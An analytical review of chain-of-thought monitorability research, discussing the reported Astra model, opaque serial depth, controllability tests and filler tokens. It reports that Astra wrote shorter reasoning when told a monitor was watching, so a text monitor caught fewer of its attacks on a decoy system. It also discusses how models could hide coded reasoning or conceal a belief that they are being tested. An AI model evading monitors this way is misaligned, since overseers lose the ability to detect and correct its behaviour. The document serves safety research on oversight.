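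Two days before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source familiar with its development. According to Fortune, only part of the model uses the method. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) collected the reactions. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the recurrence but replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

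Hashim takes the reply to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could not do much in one step. Some critics objected more to the precedent than to the amount of unwritten reasoning, because they think no company should trade any monitorability for performance. Pachocki was an awkward target for that objection. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

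Recurrent depth lengthens the differentiable computation between sampled tokens, and no public evidence indicates that Astra also carries continuous thoughts from one token to the next. If Pachocki's figure is accurate, a gradient in Astra therefore crosses at most about twice as many layers as in GPT-4 before sampling stops it. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot convert this ratio into a number of layers.

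### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind gave this quantity a name. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation, each step depending on the one before, that passes through no readable text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since proposed a version that anyone who knows a model's architecture can calculate. It treats the model as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two 32-bit numbers into one, and counts the gates along the longest unread path. For an ordinary language model with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $s$ tokens, the depth is roughly

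$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 s\rceil + 17\big).$$

The logarithms appear because a circuit can add up many numbers in pairs, and each round of pairing halves how many are left.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a context window of 131,072 tokens. Each layer adds $4 \times 13 + 17 + 17 = 86$ gates to the model's depth, for a total of 5,160. The table compares this model with a looped version that runs every layer twice, and with versions that reason in continuous thoughts.

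| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Layers on the longest unread path | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 written tokens | 60 | 5,160 |
| Looped | 1,000 written tokens | 120 | 10,320 |
| Continuous thoughts | 6 thoughts | 420 | 36,120 |
| Continuous thoughts | 1,000 thoughts | 60,060 | about 5.2 million |

Written tokens don't add to the depth, because each sampled token ends the unread path of computation and attention passes information only to higher layers. Looping multiplies the depth by a fixed factor, however long the model reasons, while each continuous thought adds more depth. To match the model with a thousand continuous thoughts, the looped model would have to run its layers about a thousand times for each token.

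Redwood Research reports that no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Using loops to double a model's depth keeps it close to existing designs by this measure, though Redwood notes that the increase equals years of growth at the usual pace.

Opaque serial depth depends on which tokens count as readable. Redwood counts a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text or similar material, the model has not since gained new kinds of output, and training does not backpropagate through the token. The last condition rests on the argument about gradients. Redwood expects backpropagation to change what a representation means in ways a human would not understand, whereas reinforcement learning mostly searches among texts that derive from pretraining. Even ordinary tokens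 would fail this condition if the language model was trained with Havrylov and Titov's approximation to sampling. The definition of opaque serial depth therefore assumes part of the argument about gradients, so a high value is not evidence that the argument is right.

Depth is also a poor guide to what a decoder can read. SIM-CoT's thoughts count as fully opaque, although its decoder can often write out the steps they represent. Conversely, text counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it unintelligible. Some of the variation between models is an artefact too. Redwood attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in the definition, because the model's long chains do very little computation.

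### What Astra leaves unwritten

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in monitorability compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the tested model did. The question may be whether a planted hint changed an answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether a program cheats. OpenAI scores the monitor the same way Xiong and colleagues do.

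OpenAI had found in 2025 that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, so it compared Astra and Sol at equal lengths as well as at equal settings. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as the chains grew longer. Most of the overall difference arose because Astra writes shorter chains, which often omit the evidence the monitor needs, and more often writes none. A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint.

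In two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even at longer matched lengths. One of these tests added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its written reasoning seemed independent of the opinion. Ferreira and colleagues found much the same in small models they trained to reason in words.

OpenAI also tested directly for coded reasoning by asking Astra to solve mathematics problems in secret while doing a programming job. The problems take the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Under these conditions, Astra could solve problems that Sol failed, but a monitor that could read the full record always noticed the mathematics. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

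This is the best evidence from a frontier model that hidden reasoning in words is hard to acquire, and it agrees with what Schulz and colleagues found in smaller models. But the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to recognise than, for example, a biased judgment. Also, OpenAI only asked Astra to hide the work and did not reward it for succeeding over thousands of attempts. The result therefore shows that ordinary training did not produce a code for hiding reasoning, but it does not show how long training that rewarded hiding would take to produce one.

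Astra needs to write much less than Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems that each model can solve half the time without written reasoning, expressing difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. AISI warns that test problems may have leaked into Astra's training data and inflated its figure. If even half of the increase is real, a good deal of reasoning that a text monitor could once read is no longer written down.

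The cause of Astra's lower monitorability is in dispute. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models, but that statement does not cover how much Astra can do without writing. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Both could be right, since a deeper model might leave more steps unwritten without gaining more control over the steps it writes.

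### Control over written reasoning

OpenAI began publishing measurements of that control in March 2026 with *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The test set, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Controllability, the share of chains that comply, ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent across 13 models. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

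Larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both made compliance less likely, and reinforcement learning cut the score of OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, more than tenfold. Scores rose slightly when researchers told models that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time, but did not know why it was low or whether it would stay low.

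Controllability soon rose. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the OLMo result. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and is still investigating the cause. One possible cause is spillover from training on outputs, described in the previous section.

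A single slip breaks most of these instructions, so they are harder to follow over a longer chain. If slips were equally likely throughout a chain of 1,000 tokens, Astra's score would mean it keeps the rule in 95 percent of 100-token stretches, compared with 83 percent for Sol and 67 percent for GPT-5.5. At 5,000 tokens, Astra would succeed only about 8 percent of the time. These figures are rough because real slips probably cluster, but AISI also found that control declines considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. A model doing a long calculation in a hidden code would have to keep using the code correctly despite this decline.

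Some of Astra's successes are less alarming than they look. In one example, Astra was asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The description did not encode the answer, and Astra did not need it to, because a model can recall a fact like this without writing any reasoning.

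Controllability measures only the ability to write a code. In the one-bit example, a model that can follow arbitrary rules about its wording can set the sender's weight $a$ high, while the reader's weight $v$ may still be zero. But a high $a$ makes it much easier to learn to read the code. With $a = 2$, the word matches the bit 88 percent of the time, and the reader needs about one sample to detect this, compared with 400 at $a = 0.1$. Rising controllability could therefore remove some of the protection that trial-and-reward learning gives to text, if a model came to use a consistent rule without being told to.

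A model can also evade a monitor by writing less. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote much shorter chains of thought when told that a monitor was reading them, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks on a decoy system. Monitors that also saw the model's actions still caught every attack. AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors, with more unclear phrases, though a reader could generally follow the reasoning.

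### Where the changes come from

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues examined which stages of development make models harder to monitor. They measured two proxies: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain when it writes one. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved performance without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over the chain. They call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that together they point to models becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

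Pretraining is measured here by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always split its probability equally among four tokens would have a perplexity of four. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's internal figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, tested on text from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning holds, the pressure on monitorability from pretraining alone has grown sharply this year.

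In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for this link and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their models. The correlation is strong, but models with lower perplexity also tend to differ in size, data and architecture, so the correlation alone cannot isolate the effect of perplexity.

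The effect of perplexity is more relevant to the argument about gradients than the dispute over loops is. Pretraining uses no reward or monitor, and it adjusts hidden states by the pathwise gradient, including through attention to earlier positions. Better pretraining appears to make a model more able to reason without writing, even when the architecture stays the same. Over the same period, OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning in sampled text. This pattern would be expected if gradients build unwritten computation more easily than reinforcement learning builds hidden writing. But it would also be expected if better models just need to write less down, so it supports the argument only weakly.

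The results for reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile, because it sharply reduced controllability in OLMo-3 but raised it in Astra. The models, tasks and amounts of training differed, and OLMo-3's reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, where following instructions about style earns no reward. The effect thus seems to depend on what the training rewards, so developers cannot assume that more reinforcement learning will keep written reasoning hard to control.

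Tests by Britain's AISI point in the same direction as OpenAI's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Meaningless tokens that help

A model can also do computation that it doesn't write down while it produces or reads text. In July 2026, researchers reported that meaningless filler tokens can improve a model's answers. Each token gives the model another position at which to compute. Suppose a question requires adding up five products. The model could compute one product at each of five filler positions, all in the same layers, then collect the results through attention and add them up at the position where it writes the answer.

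Filler adds parallel computation without lengthening the chain of steps. In the 60-layer example, adding 300 dots leaves the depth at 5,160, because the calculation already allows for the full length of the text. Opaque serial depth therefore doesn't measure any benefit the model gets from the dots. A test of unwritten reasoning that demands an immediate answer doesn't measure it either. The pause tokens that Aswal and colleagues trained a small model to use have a similar function.

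Filler is an extreme case for a monitor that reads only text, because the dots are the same whatever the model computes at those positions. The information is in the hidden states, where a decoder like the one in *Reading Between the Dots* might still find it. The model has not hidden a message in the dots, since replacing them with other dots would change nothing.

### Equal scores, different hidden states

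The measurements in this section do not test how easily a decoder can read the information a model stores. Suppose two copies of a model both notice a flaw in the program grading their work. One stores this fact in a direction that a logit lens decodes as "cheat", and the other stores it in a direction that the lens barely detects. If both copies then write the same text and the same answer, a text monitor would give them the same score. They could also have the same opaque serial depth, solve the same problems without writing, and follow instructions about their wording equally well.

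The measurements can limit the possibilities. If a model cannot carry out a harmful plan without written reasoning, some of that reasoning should appear in the text, as Korbak and colleagues argued. The length of task a model can complete without writing indicates how complex a plan it might carry out without written reasoning, and for Astra that limit appears to have risen almost ninefold in one generation. But storing a single fact, such as the belief that a task is a test, takes almost no depth or time. A model well below the limit could still store that fact where no decoder is applied.

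Telling the two copies apart requires access to their hidden states. OpenAI lists monitoring of internal activations among the alternatives it is investigating, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders already translate hidden states in frontier models. A developer with a looped model could also apply the replacement test after each loop. The developer could repeat this with two, four and eight loops, training a separate translator for each, to see whether a longer differentiable path leads training to put more information the model relies on where the translator misses it.
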